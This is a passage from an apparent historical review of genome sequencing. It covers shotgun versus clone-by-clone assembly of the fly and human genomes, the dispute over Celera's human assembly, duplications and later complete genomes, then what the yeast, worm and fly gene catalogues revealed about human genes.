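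A wider comparison with 104 finished clones showed about one difference per 11,000 bases outside repeats. Adams and colleagues put the accuracy at 99.99% in unique sequence and 99.5% in the most repetitive parts. They found all but six of 2,783 known fly genes in the assembly, and thought some or all of the six might not be fly genes.

The sponsors of the public human project were cautious about the result. In NHGRI's *Science Papers on the Genome Sequence of Fruitfly (Drosophila Melanogaster)* (2000), Collins concluded that whole-genome shotgun sequencing could work for "such an organism". Rubin told HHMI that the method had worked better than most people expected and that he thought it would work for humans, though the human problems were more complex. Both were right to separate whether it worked for the fly from whether it would work for humans, since sequencing the fly had hardly tested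 Green's objections about large duplications and differences between people.

### Finishing the fly

Myers and colleagues expected that finishing would take about as much effort as in a clone-by-clone project. In a sample of plant BACs, sequencers had to close 3.8 gaps by hand per 99 kb, compared with 2.0 in the fly. However, the plant BACs had only about 8.6-fold coverage, so the difference is weak evidence for comparing the two methods. The fly also had several hundred gaps caused by repeats, and these gaps tended to be larger.

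Groups at Berkeley Lab and Baylor College of Medicine in Houston did most of the finishing, and went back to working one clone at a time. They used the BAC map to sort Celera's reads into 950 overlapping regions, added the light sequence from each BAC, and reassembled each region separately with Green's program PHRAP. This gave them a second assembly, made from mostly the same reads by different software, to compare with the first. They also checked restriction fragment lengths for each BAC, as the worm groups had done with cosmids.

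The finished version, Release 3, appeared in December 2002. It contained 116.9 Mb of sequence and had 44 gaps. One chromosome arm, 27.9 Mb long, had no gaps. The estimated error rate was below one in 100,000 bases across almost the entire sequence.

Celniker and colleagues also used Release 3 to test the earlier assembly much more strictly. That assembly, Release 2, had 1,107 known gaps. The finishers found another 424 places where more than 20 bases were missing or extra, with no sign of a problem in the sequence. They also found seven large assembly errors, all with mobile elements at their edges. In one, 54 kb of tangled repeats turned out to be a single 10 kb element. Six of the seven errors added or removed sequence without rearranging it, so comparing marker order could not have detected them.

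The *Adh* region was a good sample of most of the genome, but not of the X chromosome. Outside mobile elements, Release 2 had one error in 22,000 bases on the other chromosomes, close to the rate around *Adh*, and one in 5,000 on the X. Only 380 of the 1,572 mobile elements in Release 3 had been exactly right in Release 2. Of these, 323 were shorter than 900 bases, short enough for two reads to cover. The public group had sequenced the other 57 separately, so the shotgun assembly had not reproduced any longer element correctly.

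Green was right to expect trouble with repeats, but his prediction about finishing was less accurate. He had assumed that a whole-genome project could not keep track of its fragments, and that finishers would have to copy missing DNA out of the whole genome by PCR, which is expensive and unreliable. In the fly project, finishers could retrieve the original 10 kb clones, which were ideal because they were long enough to span most gaps and short enough to sequence easily. However, the fly project had fewer than two million clones to track, while Green's argument concerned some 50 million human clones.

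Celera meanwhile improved the assembly program and ran it twice more on the shotgun data, with about 2% more reads than before. Celniker and colleagues scored all three shotgun-only assemblies against Release 3.

| | Original | March 2001 | July 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | 2,173 | 2,315 | 1,130 |
| Errors per 10 kb in unique sequence | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Errors per 10 kb in scattered repeats | 78 | 16 | 10 |
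| Errors per 10 kb in tandem repeats | 95 | 61 | 49 |

Because the reads were almost the same each time, most of the improvement must have come from the software. The original program had a bug in the step that used mates to place repeat reads. Once Celera fixed it, the program no longer needed to place repeat reads without mates, a step that had caused most of the errors in mobile elements. A later version also corrected reads before assembly by comparing them with one another. Errors in scattered repeats fell to about an eighth of the original rate, but those in tandem repeats only halved, which suggests tandem repeats were closer to the limit of what such short reads could resolve.

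The new versions also worked without a list of known repeats, which made the program more useful for species whose repeats nobody had catalogued. The fly was useful for finding and measuring these faults because it had an independent finished sequence. But as a pilot for the human genome, it came too late to be fully useful, because Celera published its human assembly in 2001, before researchers could use Release 3 to see in full where the program went wrong.

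Celniker's co-authors included Rubin, Venter and Myers, so their advice on sequencing the next genome came from both sides of the collaboration. They recommended reading 2 kb and 10 kb fragments from the whole genome to twelvefold coverage and adding a small number of BAC ends. They would still fingerprint BACs along each chromosome to find merged repeats and check the assembly, but would now sequence only the ends of the BACs. The same month, Powledge's *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* described whole-genome shotgun as a conventional way to sequence a genome.

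## 1996 to 2022: what carried over to the human genome and what did not

Large-scale sequencing of human DNA began before the worm genome was finished and before Celera had sequenced any of the fly genome. In *The Common Thread*, Sulston (2002) recalls an email Waterston sent him in about 1994, headed "an indecent proposal". Waterston explained in detail how their two centres could complete the human genome if each raised its output to 200 Mb a year. At the time they were sequencing 10 Mb or less.

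At the new rate the two centres together would have needed seven and a half years. The proposal was more plausible than it sounded, because the worm groups had been doubling their output every year and a twentyfold increase takes between four and five doublings. Waterston also proposed doing more of the reading before the finishing, whereas the worm groups had kept the two in step.

The American funders were more cautious. In April 1996, the month the yeast sequencers released the last of their genome, the US institute announced a trial of large-scale human sequencing at six centres. NHGRI's *Pilot Study Explores Feasibility of Sequencing Human DNA* (1996) gives the trial's budget as $60 million over three years. Human Genome News' *NCHGR Initiates Sequencing Pilot Projects* (1996) adds that the centres expected to sequence about 3% of human DNA, or 90 Mb, in the first two years. If that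 used two thirds of the money, it would have cost about 44 cents a base, just under the 50-cent threshold the agencies had set in 1990.

After years of work on yeast and the worm, the funders still wanted a pilot on human DNA, which they also used to choose among the centres. BioWorld lists first-year grants totalling $18.8 million, with the largest share, $6.7 million, going to Waterston's centre at Washington University. By early 1999 the average cost had fallen to between 20 and 30 cents a base, and the best centres made fewer than ten errors per million bases. The institute then gave $81.6 million to three of the six groups, at Washington University, the Whitehead Institute and Baylor College of Medicine. The Wellcome Trust set aside about $77 million for a year's human sequencing at the Sanger Centre. Washington University and the Sanger Centre, two of the four main recipients, were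 the centres that had sequenced the worm.

### What the worm centres brought with them

The worm centres had staff, machines and methods that they could use on human DNA with little change. A robot that picks bacterial colonies off plates, for example, works equally well whichever species' DNA the bacteria carry. Elaine Mardis, who ran technology development at Washington University, told Inside Precision Medicine that nobody sold robots for dull jobs like this, so her engineers and biologists had to build them.

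The public project also kept the worm's clone-by-clone method, but used BACs of about 170 kb instead of cosmids. Waterston, Lander and Sulston justify this choice in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002) much as Green had in 1997, arguing that skipping the map would save little and might make finishing far more expensive. A team at Washington University fingerprinted the human clones with a restriction enzyme, as the worm mappers had done. The human map used 354,000 BACs, about 20 times the number of cosmids in the worm map, so about 400 times as many pairs could match by accident.

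The amount of checking grew in proportion. Collins and colleagues report that the finished genome had about 27,000 joins between neighbouring clones, and that eight chromosome coordinators tracked whether each join was justified. Separately, each centre had a random sample of its sequences rechecked by two other centres.

None of the small-genome projects had moved as fast as the last phase of the human project. Celera's launch in May 1998 persuaded Sulston that the public centres might have to adopt Waterston's order of work after all. In February 1999, when the centres had sequenced less than 15% of the genome, Francis Collins asked them to produce a rough draft by the spring of 2000, 18 months ahead of schedule. To do so, they had to increase their output about tenfold within months. Collins and colleagues admit that, in their experience, attempts to grow more than two- or threefold in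 a year had nearly always failed.

The centres managed it with a lot of money and new capillary machines, which worked badly for the first few months. By January 2000, 20 centres in six countries were reading a combined 1,000 bases a second, enough to cover the human genome once every 35 days.

The table compares the four projects, but its measures are not strictly comparable because the small projects reported their work in different ways. The yeast and worm outputs are averages over the whole project, while the fly output is raw sequence, which covered each base about 15 times.

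| Genome | Cost per finished base | Output | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | About $2.50 in the European network's later phases, from CORDIS | 1.7 Mb a year, calculated from Goffeau and colleagues | Estimated at 3 in 10,000 by Goffeau and colleagues |
| Worm | No comparable figure | 12 Mb a year, calculated from the C. elegans Sequencing Consortium | Standard of less than 1 in 10,000, from the same consortium |
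| Fly | No comparable figure | 1,700 Mb of raw reads in 1999, calculated from Myers and colleagues | Less than 1 in 100,000 after finishing, from Celniker and colleagues |
| Human | Target of 25 cents, result under 9 cents, from Collins and colleagues | Target of 500 Mb a year, result over 1,400 Mb, from Collins and colleagues | Standard of 1 in 10,000, from Collins and colleagues |

At the yeast network's price, 3,000 Mb of human DNA would have cost $7.5 billion, compared with $270 million at nine cents a base. Collins and colleagues attribute the fall in price to better enzymes and dyes, automated preparation of DNA, laboratory software and the capillary machines. The worm project helped develop some of these, but others came from instrument makers, who would have had a market in human sequencing anyway. The figures therefore support the modest claim that small genomes let the centres learn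 while human DNA was still too expensive to sequence.

### Repeats in flies and in humans

The fly project had shown that whole-genome shotgun sequencing could work on an animal. But at a meeting two months after the fly papers, geneticists were still debating whether it would work on larger genomes (Strivens, 2000, *Life Will Never Be the Same*). Much of the doubt concerned repeated sequences.

Repeats make up about half of the human genome, twice the share that Weber and Myers had assumed in their simulation. The figure for the fly depends on what counts as a repeat. Celera's program flagged about 9% of its fly sequence, while Waterston, Lander and Sulston put the repeat content of the fly's euchromatin at 3%. Over 40% of the fly genome is repetitive if the heterochromatin is included, but the project left out this DNA, the hardest part of the genome, which is partly why the fly was an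 easy test.

The length and similarity of repeats affect assembly more than their total amount does. Most human repeats are copies of mobile elements no more than a few kilobases long, and a pair of reads from a 10 kb fragment can span one of these, as in the fly. But about 5% of the human genome consists of segmental duplications, which are stretches of at least 1 kb that occur in two or more copies with over 90% identity. Some are hundreds of kilobases long, too long to be spanned by Celera's longest human fragments, which were 50 kb.

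In principle, a program could use the small differences between two copies of a duplicated sequence to tell them apart. If the copies are 98% identical, a 550-base read would include about 11 differences. But the program also has to tolerate errors in the reads, and Celera's human DNA came from five people, whose sequences differ slightly. Celera's program therefore treated all overlaps of at least 94% similarity as equally good, so reads from 98% identical copies looked as if they came from the same place.

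The program's other defence, checking for blocks with too many reads, was weaker in humans because Celera read the human genome only about five times over. A new read began roughly every 107 bases, compared with every 38 in the fly. By the scoring formula from the fly project, a unique block typically had to be 3.5 kb long, rather than 1.2 kb, before the program could classify it as unique.

### The dispute over Celera's human assembly

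Celera and the public project published their drafts of the human genome in the same week of February 2001. Celera presented its draft as a success for whole-genome shotgun sequencing. A year later, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who led three of the largest public centres, argued that Celera's paper had not tested the method.

In 1998, Craig Venter projected that tenfold coverage of the human genome would leave fewer than 5,000 contigs. The formula for gaps left by chance gives almost exactly that number for a genome of 2,900 Mb, so Venter was in effect predicting that there would be no other gaps. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, predicted more than 100,000 separate pieces, far too many to place on the chromosomes.

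Celera's paper could not show whether the whole-genome or the clone-by-clone method was better, because the company had stopped at 5.1-fold coverage and combined its reads with the public project's freely available sequence. Celera published two joint assemblies and none from its own reads alone. For the compartmentalised assembly, which was used for all of the paper's biological analysis, Celera first sorted the data into 3,845 regions using the public clones and maps. This made it a version of the clone-by-clone method. The other was closer to a true whole-genome assembly, and the argument was mainly about how Celera had added the public data to it.

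Celera had cut the public sequence into artificial reads of 550 bases, each of which overlapped the next by half. The toy genome from the first section shows the effect with reads of four letters:

```
ACAGAGTCCAGT
ACAG
  AGAG
    AGTC
      TCCA
        CAGT
```

Evenly spaced reads at twofold coverage overlap generously at every join and leave no gaps. Random reads at the same coverage would leave e^(−2), or about 14%, of the sequence unread. Waterston and colleagues argued that the evenly spaced reads therefore implicitly carried the public project's assembly into Celera's program.

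To test this, they cut up the finished sequence of human chromosome 22 in three ways and ran a different assembly program, ARACHNE, on each set of reads. They measured the results by N50, the length such that half of the assembled sequence is in contigs at least that long. Evenly spaced twofold reads gave an N50 of 421 kb. Random twofold reads gave less than 2 kb, and random fivefold reads, similar in quantity to Celera's data, gave 11 kb.

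They also pointed out that the joint whole-genome assembly had 118,968 scaffolds, close to what Olson had expected. Scaffolds longer than 30 kb were few enough for Celera to place using the public project's maps, but they contained only about 80% of the euchromatin. The two sides' drafts each contained 89 to 92% of the euchromatin.

Waterston and colleagues expected whole-genome shotgun to produce useful drafts of mammalian genomes as software improved, and cited early results from the mouse as encouraging. The Sanger Centre had been less careful in 2001. Its *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* concluded that pure whole-genome shotgun had failed for the human genome, although the same page complained that Celera had never tried to assemble its own data alone, which would mean that the method had not been tested.

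### Celera's reply

Myers, Sutton and colleagues (2002), in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, replied within weeks that their critics had run their simulation on the wrong kind of sequence. Celera had cut up 677,708 separate contigs from individual BACs, not the public project's finished assembly. The contigs were mostly 6 to 8 kb long, with no information about their order, and many had errors near their ends. Chromosome 22, by contrast, was finished sequence, and it was only about 1% of the genome, so each kind of repeat had about a hundredth as many copies to complicate assembly.

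They repeated the simulation with Celera's own program and made it more realistic in steps:

| Evenly spaced reads from | Similarity required | N50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 22 alone | 100% | 2,489 kb |
| Chromosome 22 alone | 94% | 256 kb |
| Chromosome 22, assembled along with all the other public data | 94% | 20 kb |
| All the public data | 94% | 6.8 kb |

This seriously weakens the argument that the public assembly would reassemble itself, because the huge contigs in the critics' test depended on perfect data from one chromosome. But it does not remove the objection entirely. Even in the third row, the evenly spaced reads from chromosome 22 gave longer contigs than the 11 kb that Waterston and colleagues had obtained from fivefold random reads under much easier conditions. The public data must have helped Celera's program build contigs, at least where the public sequence was already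 good.

Myers and colleagues had a stronger case about long-range order. Half of Celera's sequence was in scaffolds longer than 3.56 Mb, compared with 0.27 Mb for the public draft. That order came from Celera's 27 million paired reads and could not have come from thousands of unordered 8 kb pieces. After removing redundant sequence, Myers and colleagues also found about 420 Mb, or 15% of the combined total, in only one of the two drafts. The public draft did better on repeats, and Celera's had more of the unique sequence.

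They also conceded that neither of their assemblies was a completely "pure" application of the method. Phil Green, who had argued against the method in 1997, considered this the central issue. He told Maher (2002), in *Public private genome debate resurfaces*, that Celera's paper had explicitly claimed a whole-genome assembly, and he accused Mark Adams of backing away from the claim. Green had a good case about what the paper had demonstrated, but nobody outside Celera could yet check whether the company's data would have been enough.

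### An assembly from Celera's reads

In February 2004 Celera's scientists and their collaborators published the missing assembly in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail, Sutton and colleagues, 2004). They had made it in December 2001 from Celera's 27 million reads, at 5.3-fold coverage, without the public project's clone sequences. They still used 104,000 pairs of BAC end reads from public laboratories, and public marker maps to place the scaffolds on chromosomes.

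By then the public project had a nearly complete reference sequence, known as Build 34, against which they could score the earlier drafts.

| Assembly | Share of reference covered | Share of covered sequence in the right order | Scaffold N50 | Segmental duplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celera, joint whole-genome, November 2000 | 87% | 80% | 3.6 Mb | 27 Mb |
| Celera, compartmentalised, January 2001 | 88% | 79% | 3.0 Mb | 55 Mb |
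| Public, December 2000 | 87% | 73% | 0.3 Mb | 108 Mb |
| Celera, own reads, December 2001 | 93% | 96% | 29 Mb | 70 Mb |
| Public, December 2001 | 93% | 77% | 0.6 Mb | 120 Mb |

The fourth row shows that Celera's reads could produce a good draft of the human genome, better ordered than the public draft of the same month. Most of the 211,493 contigs were in 330 large scaffolds. Istrail and colleagues also ran the same software on both data sets combined to measure what the public sequence added, and this recovered another 3.4% of the genome.

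They also answered the charge of disguised copying by comparing which parts of the reference each draft covered, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means that one draft contains everything in the other. Celera's joint whole-genome assembly scored 0.20 against the public draft, and the later assembly, which used none of the public clone sequence, scored 0.21. If the joint assembly had mainly reproduced the public draft, it should have scored higher. However, the scale measures only whether a region is present, not whose reads supplied the sequence in the regions that both drafts covered.

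The new assembly therefore did not settle the original complaint. Celera had improved its software after the disputed paper, particularly while assembling the mouse genome, so its success in December 2001 does not show that the data would have assembled as well a year earlier. In *Celera defends human sequence* (Holding, 2004), Venter said he hoped the new assembly would end "all this whining". Waterston replied that the sequence still had many holes and that the comparison would have been more useful three years earlier. He also doubted that shotgun sequencing was cheaper, because Rubin's group had needed years of clone-based work to finish the fly.

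The two main causes of the holes were chance and segmental duplications. The gap formula predicts about 199,000 gaps at Celera's coverage, if the program needed the same 40-base overlap as in the fly, and Istrail and colleagues counted 206,552 inside the scaffolds. Nearly all of these gaps could be due to chance, and more reads would have closed most of them. Chance should have left only about 0.5% of the bases unread, but 7.3% of the reference was missing. Istrail and colleagues calculated that about half of the missing sequence lay in gaps that finishers could close with routine methods. Of the 170 Mb missing from the scaffolds, more than 83 Mb involved segmental duplications.

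### What happened to the duplications

Geneticists who specialised in duplications then compared Celera's assembly with Build 34 in more detail. The shotgun method assembled copies less than 95% identical fairly well, but it mostly failed above about 97% identity, especially in copies longer than 15 kb. Build 34 had about 94 Mb of duplications more than 97% identical, but only 8 Mb of this appeared as duplications in the shotgun assembly. The program had merged the copies, broken them into fragments or left them out.

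On chromosome 16, for example, the reference has a 690 kb region with related copies in 28 places. In Celera's assembly, only 46 kb of that region mapped to a single place, and the whole chromosome was 17% too short. Across the genome, the assembly lacked 36 genes, including *SMN1* and *SMN2*, two almost identical genes involved in spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. Another 67 genes were incomplete.

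The fly could hardly have revealed this, because its genome has few large duplications. A pilot tests a method only against the difficulties it contains. The fly was a fair test of whether whole-genome shotgun could use paired reads to put millions of fragments in order, and that result held for humans. But even a perfect fly assembly would have been almost no evidence of how the method would handle duplications of 100 kb.

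The worm happened to be a better test in this respect. Its genome contained a 108 kb duplication, a single but real example of the problem Green had warned about. The worm groups separated the copies with mapped clones, the same method the public project used for human DNA.

Clones did not solve the problem completely. *An assessment of the sequence gaps* (Eichler, Clark and She, 2004) found that the finished human sequence still had 23 Mb of gaps in the euchromatin, and that recent duplications were the best predictor of where they occurred. About 200 Mb of heterochromatin was also missing because the project had not tried to sequence it.

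### Shotgun becomes standard, and long reads finish the genome

Both methods stayed in use after the human genome. Most later projects began with whole-genome shotgun, including the mouse, dog, pufferfish and malaria mosquito projects. Powledge reported in December 2002 that the public mouse draft was already better than the first human draft. The mouse project still used a BAC map to place its contigs and went back to BACs for finishing, much as the fly groups had.

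The mouse shotgun assembly lost duplications in the same way. When sequencers replaced it with an assembly in which 57% of the sequence came from BACs, the share of the genome identified as duplications longer than 20 kb rose more than tenfold. The geneticists who had studied Celera's human assembly proposed a compromise in which a project would first read the whole genome five to seven times, then sequence clones only from regions with more reads than expected. They estimated that the human genome would require 1,500 to 3,000 BACs under this approach, compared with the 33,000 in the public draft.

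More shotgun data helped less with gaps at duplications than with other gaps. *The Diploid Genome Sequence of an Individual Human* (2007) describes a new assembly made with Celera's program from 32 million reads, at 7.5-fold coverage. All the DNA came from one person, so differences between donors no longer confused the assembly. But the person's two copies of each chromosome still differed slightly, and the reads were still much shorter than the longest duplications.

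About 8% of the human genome could not be sequenced until machines could read much longer stretches of DNA. *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, a 2024 review, notes that no technology can yet read a human chromosome from end to end. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the first complete sequence of a human genome, apart from the Y chromosome. The consortium combined very accurate reads of about 20 kb with less accurate reads of 100 kb or more. Two copies of a duplication that differ at one base in 1,000 would show about 20 differences in a 20 kb read, but usually one or none in a read from the 1990s.

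To make the problem easier, the consortium also used a cell line from an abnormal pregnancy in which both sets of chromosomes were copies of a single set from the father. The two sets were almost identical, so there was little risk of confusing differences between them with differences between repeats. Celera had benefited similarly from using an inbred strain of fly. The cell line had no Y chromosome, which geneticists completed separately in 2023. According to *Beef Cattle Genome Project* (2024), a review that covers the methods involved, the Y chromosome added more than 30 Mb to the reference, along with 110 genes, 41 of which probably encode proteins.

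## After the sequences: what the gene catalogues showed and left unexplained

Each of the three projects produced a nearly complete list of an organism's protein-coding genes. The first published lists had about 5,900 genes for yeast, 19,000 for the worm and 13,600 for the fly. Few biologists had expected the fly to have fewer genes than the worm, since many had assumed that a more complicated animal would need more. A fly has wings, legs and compound eyes, and its brain has more than 140,000 nerve cells, compared with 302 in the whole worm. The human genome also has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

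### Why a fly can have fewer genes than a worm

The fly sequencers and their colleagues compared the three genomes in March 2000, when they published the fly sequence. Within each organism, they matched every protein against all the others and grouped the close relatives, which usually descend from a single duplicated gene. Counting each group once gives the number of distinct families. The table shows their results, with the bacterium *Haemophilus* for comparison. Their totals for yeast and the worm differ slightly from those first published.

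| | *Haemophilus* | Yeast | Worm | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted genes | 1,709 | 6,241 | 18,424 | 13,601 |
| Extra copies from duplication | 284 | 1,858 | 8,971 | 5,536 |
| Distinct families | 1,425 | 4,383 | 9,453 | 8,065 |

The worm has 4,823 more genes than the fly, but 3,435 of these are extra copies, so it has only 17% more gene families. Both animals have about twice as many families as single-celled yeast.

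G-protein-coupled receptors, which sit in the cell surface and respond to signals from outside, account for about a fifth of the difference in gene number between the worm and the fly. The worm has roughly 1,100 of them and the fly about 160. Most of the worm's seem to detect chemicals in its surroundings, which matters a great deal to an animal without eyes. Other families are larger in the fly. For example, it has 199 enzymes that resemble the digestive enzyme trypsin, while the worm has seven. Gene number therefore depends heavily on which families happened to expand, and is a poor measure of how complicated an animal is.

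Some of the fly's complexity might instead come from combining the same parts in more ways. Many proteins consist of several domains, sections that recur in different proteins and often do a particular job. By one count the fly had more proteins with multiple domains than the worm, 2,107 to 1,747, but by another the worm was slightly ahead. Both animals had at least three times as many as yeast. The comparison left out alternative splicing, in which a cell joins the pieces of one gene's RNA in different ways to make different proteins.

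Nearly 20% of fly proteins had a probable counterpart in both the worm and yeast, and these proteins presumably do jobs that all eukaryotic cells need. This is a low estimate, because the comparison required a match over at least 80% of a protein's length and so missed counterparts that share only one domain. About half of the fly's proteins resembled a known mammalian protein, compared with 36% of the worm's, so the fly looked like the better guide to human genes even though it has fewer genes than the worm.

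### How far the small genomes explained human genes

Advocates of sequencing small genomes had promised that a researcher with an unfamiliar human gene could look up its relatives in a simpler species. In July 1997 yeast geneticists compared all 6,223 of yeast's open reading frames with the mammalian proteins then in the public databases and found a clear relative for 31%. These genes were also better understood than the rest. Only 34% of them had no listed function, compared with about 61% of all yeast genes.

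A medical researcher would start from the human gene instead. In one count from the 1990s, 22 of 80 disease genes (27.5%) located by positional cloning had relatives in yeast. Geneticists using this method trace a disease through families to a region of a chromosome, then search there for the gene. They often know only that damage to the gene causes the disease, so they have the most to gain from a relative in yeast. The share was similar, 52 of 170, for disease genes found by other means.

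*Positionally cloned human disease genes* (1997) applied more sensitive methods to a similar set of more than 70 genes and found that most had some similarity to worm, yeast and bacterial proteins. But in yeast and bacteria the similarity was usually confined to single domains, and only the worm appeared to have counterparts to the whole protein for most of the genes. The share of human disease genes with a match in yeast therefore ranges from about a quarter to more than half, depending on how much of the protein has to match.

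The fly did better, with counterparts of 177 of 289 human disease genes, or 61%, according to its sequencers in 2000. Some absences made biological sense. Flies have no counterpart of the haemoglobin genes, for instance, because their tissues get oxygen from air tubes rather than from red blood cells. Other absences limited the fly's usefulness, including those of *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, genes whose mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer.

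A search could miss a gene's counterpart. The same study found no worm relative of the human cell-death gene *BCL2*, although geneticists already knew that its counterpart was *ced-9*, whose protein is only 23% identical to the human one.

Inherited colon cancer shows how yeast genes could help identify human disease genes. Tumour cells from some families had unstable short repeats in their DNA. Yeast geneticists found that mutations in *MSH2* and *MLH1* caused the same instability in yeast, and correctly predicted that the unidentified cancer genes would be relatives of these two. But they made the prediction in 1993, before most of the yeast genome had been sequenced, so its success owed more to yeast genetics than to the genome sequence.

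### Replacing yeast genes with human ones

Resemblance between two genes is only indirect evidence that they do the same job. A stronger test is to replace one with the other. In 1985 researchers kept yeast alive without its two *RAS* genes by giving it a mammalian *ras* gene. *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* outlines the usual procedure. Researchers put a human gene into yeast, remove or disable the essential yeast gene it resembles, and see whether the cells still form colonies.

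In 2015 a group of geneticists reported testing whether hundreds of human genes could replace their yeast counterparts. They started with 547 human genes that each corresponded to exactly one essential yeast gene, since a second yeast copy might have hidden the human gene's failure. They could test 414 of them. They disabled the yeast gene in one or more of three ways: turning down its activity, using a version that fails at high temperature, or deleting it. Some human genes were toxic to yeast, and in most of these cases the group could repeat the test with the human gene less active.

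The human gene could replace the yeast gene in 176 of 414 cases, or 43%. Adding earlier published results raised the share to 47%. The true figure may be a little higher, because the group's tests detected only 72% of the successful replacements that others had reported. About 90% of the successes the group could check against earlier reports were correct. If those rates apply throughout, about 220 of the 414 human genes, or 53%, can replace their yeast counterparts.

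This is a remarkable result for species whose last common ancestor lived about a billion years ago, but the sample was favourable. The 547 genes are less than 3% of human genes, and they perform tasks so basic that yeast cannot live without them. A successful exchange also shows only that the human gene can do what yeast needs, and the gene may have other roles in the human body.

The similarity between the yeast and human proteins only weakly predicted whether the human gene could replace the yeast one. Replacement usually worked when the proteins were very similar and usually failed when they were very different, but most pairs were between 20% and 50% identical, and in that range similarity predicted little. The process a gene took part in was a better predictor. Human genes replaced 17 of 19 yeast genes for making sterols, the family of molecules that includes cholesterol, but none of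 the human genes tested could replace yeast genes for the protein complexes that start DNA replication.

Human genes could fail to replace their yeast counterparts even when the two still shared a function. The proteasome, a machine that breaks down unwanted proteins, contains two kinds of ring. Human parts generally worked in one kind and failed in the other. Changing a single amino acid in one of the failed parts made it work in yeast. That part had probably changed just enough to stop fitting the neighbouring yeast parts.

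Other groups have continued this work. Cherry and colleagues report that curators have collected published evidence of successful exchanges involving 569 yeast genes and 615 human genes.

### RNA interference and microRNAs

Two of the worm's most important contributions to human biology began without its genome sequence. The first was RNA interference. Worm biologists sometimes tried to block a gene by injecting RNA complementary to the gene's messenger RNA, the cell's working copy of the gene. They expected the two strands to pair up and make the messenger unusable. In 1995 Su Guo and Kenneth Kemphues found that RNA identical to the messenger, which should not have paired with it, blocked the gene just as well.

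Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and their colleagues solved the puzzle in February 1998. They suspected that both kinds of preparation contained traces of double-stranded RNA. They purified single strands of RNA from a muscle gene called *unc-22* and found that neither strand had much effect alone, but the two together made the worms' offspring twitch, as *unc-22* mutants do. A few molecules per cell were enough, too few to block the messenger RNAs one by one. Later work showed that cells cut double-stranded RNA into pieces of about 21 to 23 bases and use these to find and destroy matching RNA. Plant biologists had seen similar silencing years earlier, but the worm experiments showed that double-stranded RNA triggers it. In 2001 Thomas Tuschl's group used short double-stranded RNAs to silence genes in human cells.

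Fire and Mello discovered RNA interference using *unc-22*, a gene biologists had already isolated, so they did not need the genome sequence. The sequence turned their discovery into a method for studying all genes, because researchers could now make RNA to match any predicted gene. By 2003 Julie Ahringer's group in Cambridge had tested about 86% of the worm's predicted genes by feeding worms bacteria that produced the matching RNA. The group saw effects for 1,722 genes, about two thirds of which had no previously known mutant effect.

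MicroRNAs, the other discovery, are short RNAs that cells make from their own genes and use to reduce the output of other genes. In 1993 Victor Ambros's laboratory found that *lin-4*, a worm gene whose mutation disturbed the timing of development, produced an RNA only about 22 bases long. Ambros's and Gary Ruvkun's laboratories found that this RNA could pair with the messenger RNA of another gene, *lin-14*, and reduced the amount of protein made from that gene. Nobody knew of anything like it in other animals, so for seven years it seemed peculiar to worms.

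In 2000 Ruvkun's laboratory described another such gene, *let-7*, with a 21-base product. This time the researchers could search the fly genome and the available human sequence, and they found exact matches in both. There are 4^21, or about 4.4 trillion, possible sequences of 21 bases, and the human genome has about six billion places where a match could start, counting both strands. If the genome's bases were in random order, the chance of an accidental match would be about one in 700. The researchers then detected the RNA in many other animals. In 2001 three groups found dozens more microRNAs in worms, flies and human cells, using genome sequences to work out where the small RNAs came from.

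Researchers discovered microRNAs by studying mutant worms, and genome sequences showed that they were widespread. The gene catalogues were little help because programs such as GeneFinder looked for genes that encode proteins. The worm's 19,000 predicted genes therefore did not include *lin-4* and *let-7*, which produce microRNAs instead.

### Deleting every yeast gene

Yeast geneticists used their catalogue more directly. Gaikani and colleagues describe how 16 laboratories set out to delete each gene in a separate strain and distribute the strains. They replaced each gene, from its first triplet to its last, with a gene for drug resistance, so that the drug would kill any cell in which the replacement had failed. For most genes, they started with cells that had two copies of every chromosome and deleted only one copy of the gene. The cells then produced spores with a single set of chromosomes.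 If the spores without the gene could not grow, the gene was essential.

The laboratories also put two 20-base sequences into each strain as barcodes, so researchers could grow thousands of strains in one flask and use the barcodes to measure each strain's share of the population. This method can reveal small growth defects. A strain that divides 5% more slowly than the others will have doubled 57 times when they have doubled 60 times, and its share relative to theirs will have fallen to an eighth of its starting value.

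The first report, in 1999, covered 2,026 deleted ORFs, of which 17% were essential. When the collection was complete in 2002, the figure was 18.7% of 5,916, or about 1,100 genes. The 1992 work on chromosome III had suggested a much lower rate, with only three of 55 disrupted genes essential. That sample was not random, because the team had disrupted newly found genes, which were less likely to be essential. If the true rate was 18.7%, a random sample of 55 would include three or fewer essential genes only about once in 200 tries.

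Another 15% of the 2002 strains grew slowly in a rich medium. Most yeast genes were therefore dispensable in favourable laboratory conditions, but according to Gaikani and colleagues, experiments eventually found that deleting any one gene had a measurable effect.

Tests of the collection in the 2002 study also showed no correlation between the genes that became more active under a stress, such as high salt, and the genes that the cell needed under that stress. This undermined a common way of guessing what genes do, because biologists had often assumed that a gene that becomes more active under a stress helps the cell survive it.

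### The yeast genes that remain unexplained

Biologists have worked out what most of the yeast genes whose functions were unknown in 1996 do, but nearly 950 of more than 6,500 ORFs, or about 15%, remain uncharacterised. This most recent total comes from *Yeast gene of unknown function YGL081W is involved in DNA damage response*, published in 2025.

Other counts are lower, mainly because they use different definitions. The Saccharomyces Genome Database sorts ORFs into "verified", "uncharacterised" and "dubious". It listed 722 as uncharacterised in August 2023, according to Gaikani and colleagues. Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2023), in *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?*, found 932 described as encoding a "protein of unknown function" in the same database two months earlier. The two numbers are compatible because biologists can verify that a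 gene makes a protein without learning what the protein does. In 2025, only 364 of the core genes, roughly those that yeast strains share, were still classed as uncharacterised.

The database's count of uncharacterised ORFs has fallen very slowly, from 728 in the January 2017 version used in *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* to 722 in August 2023.

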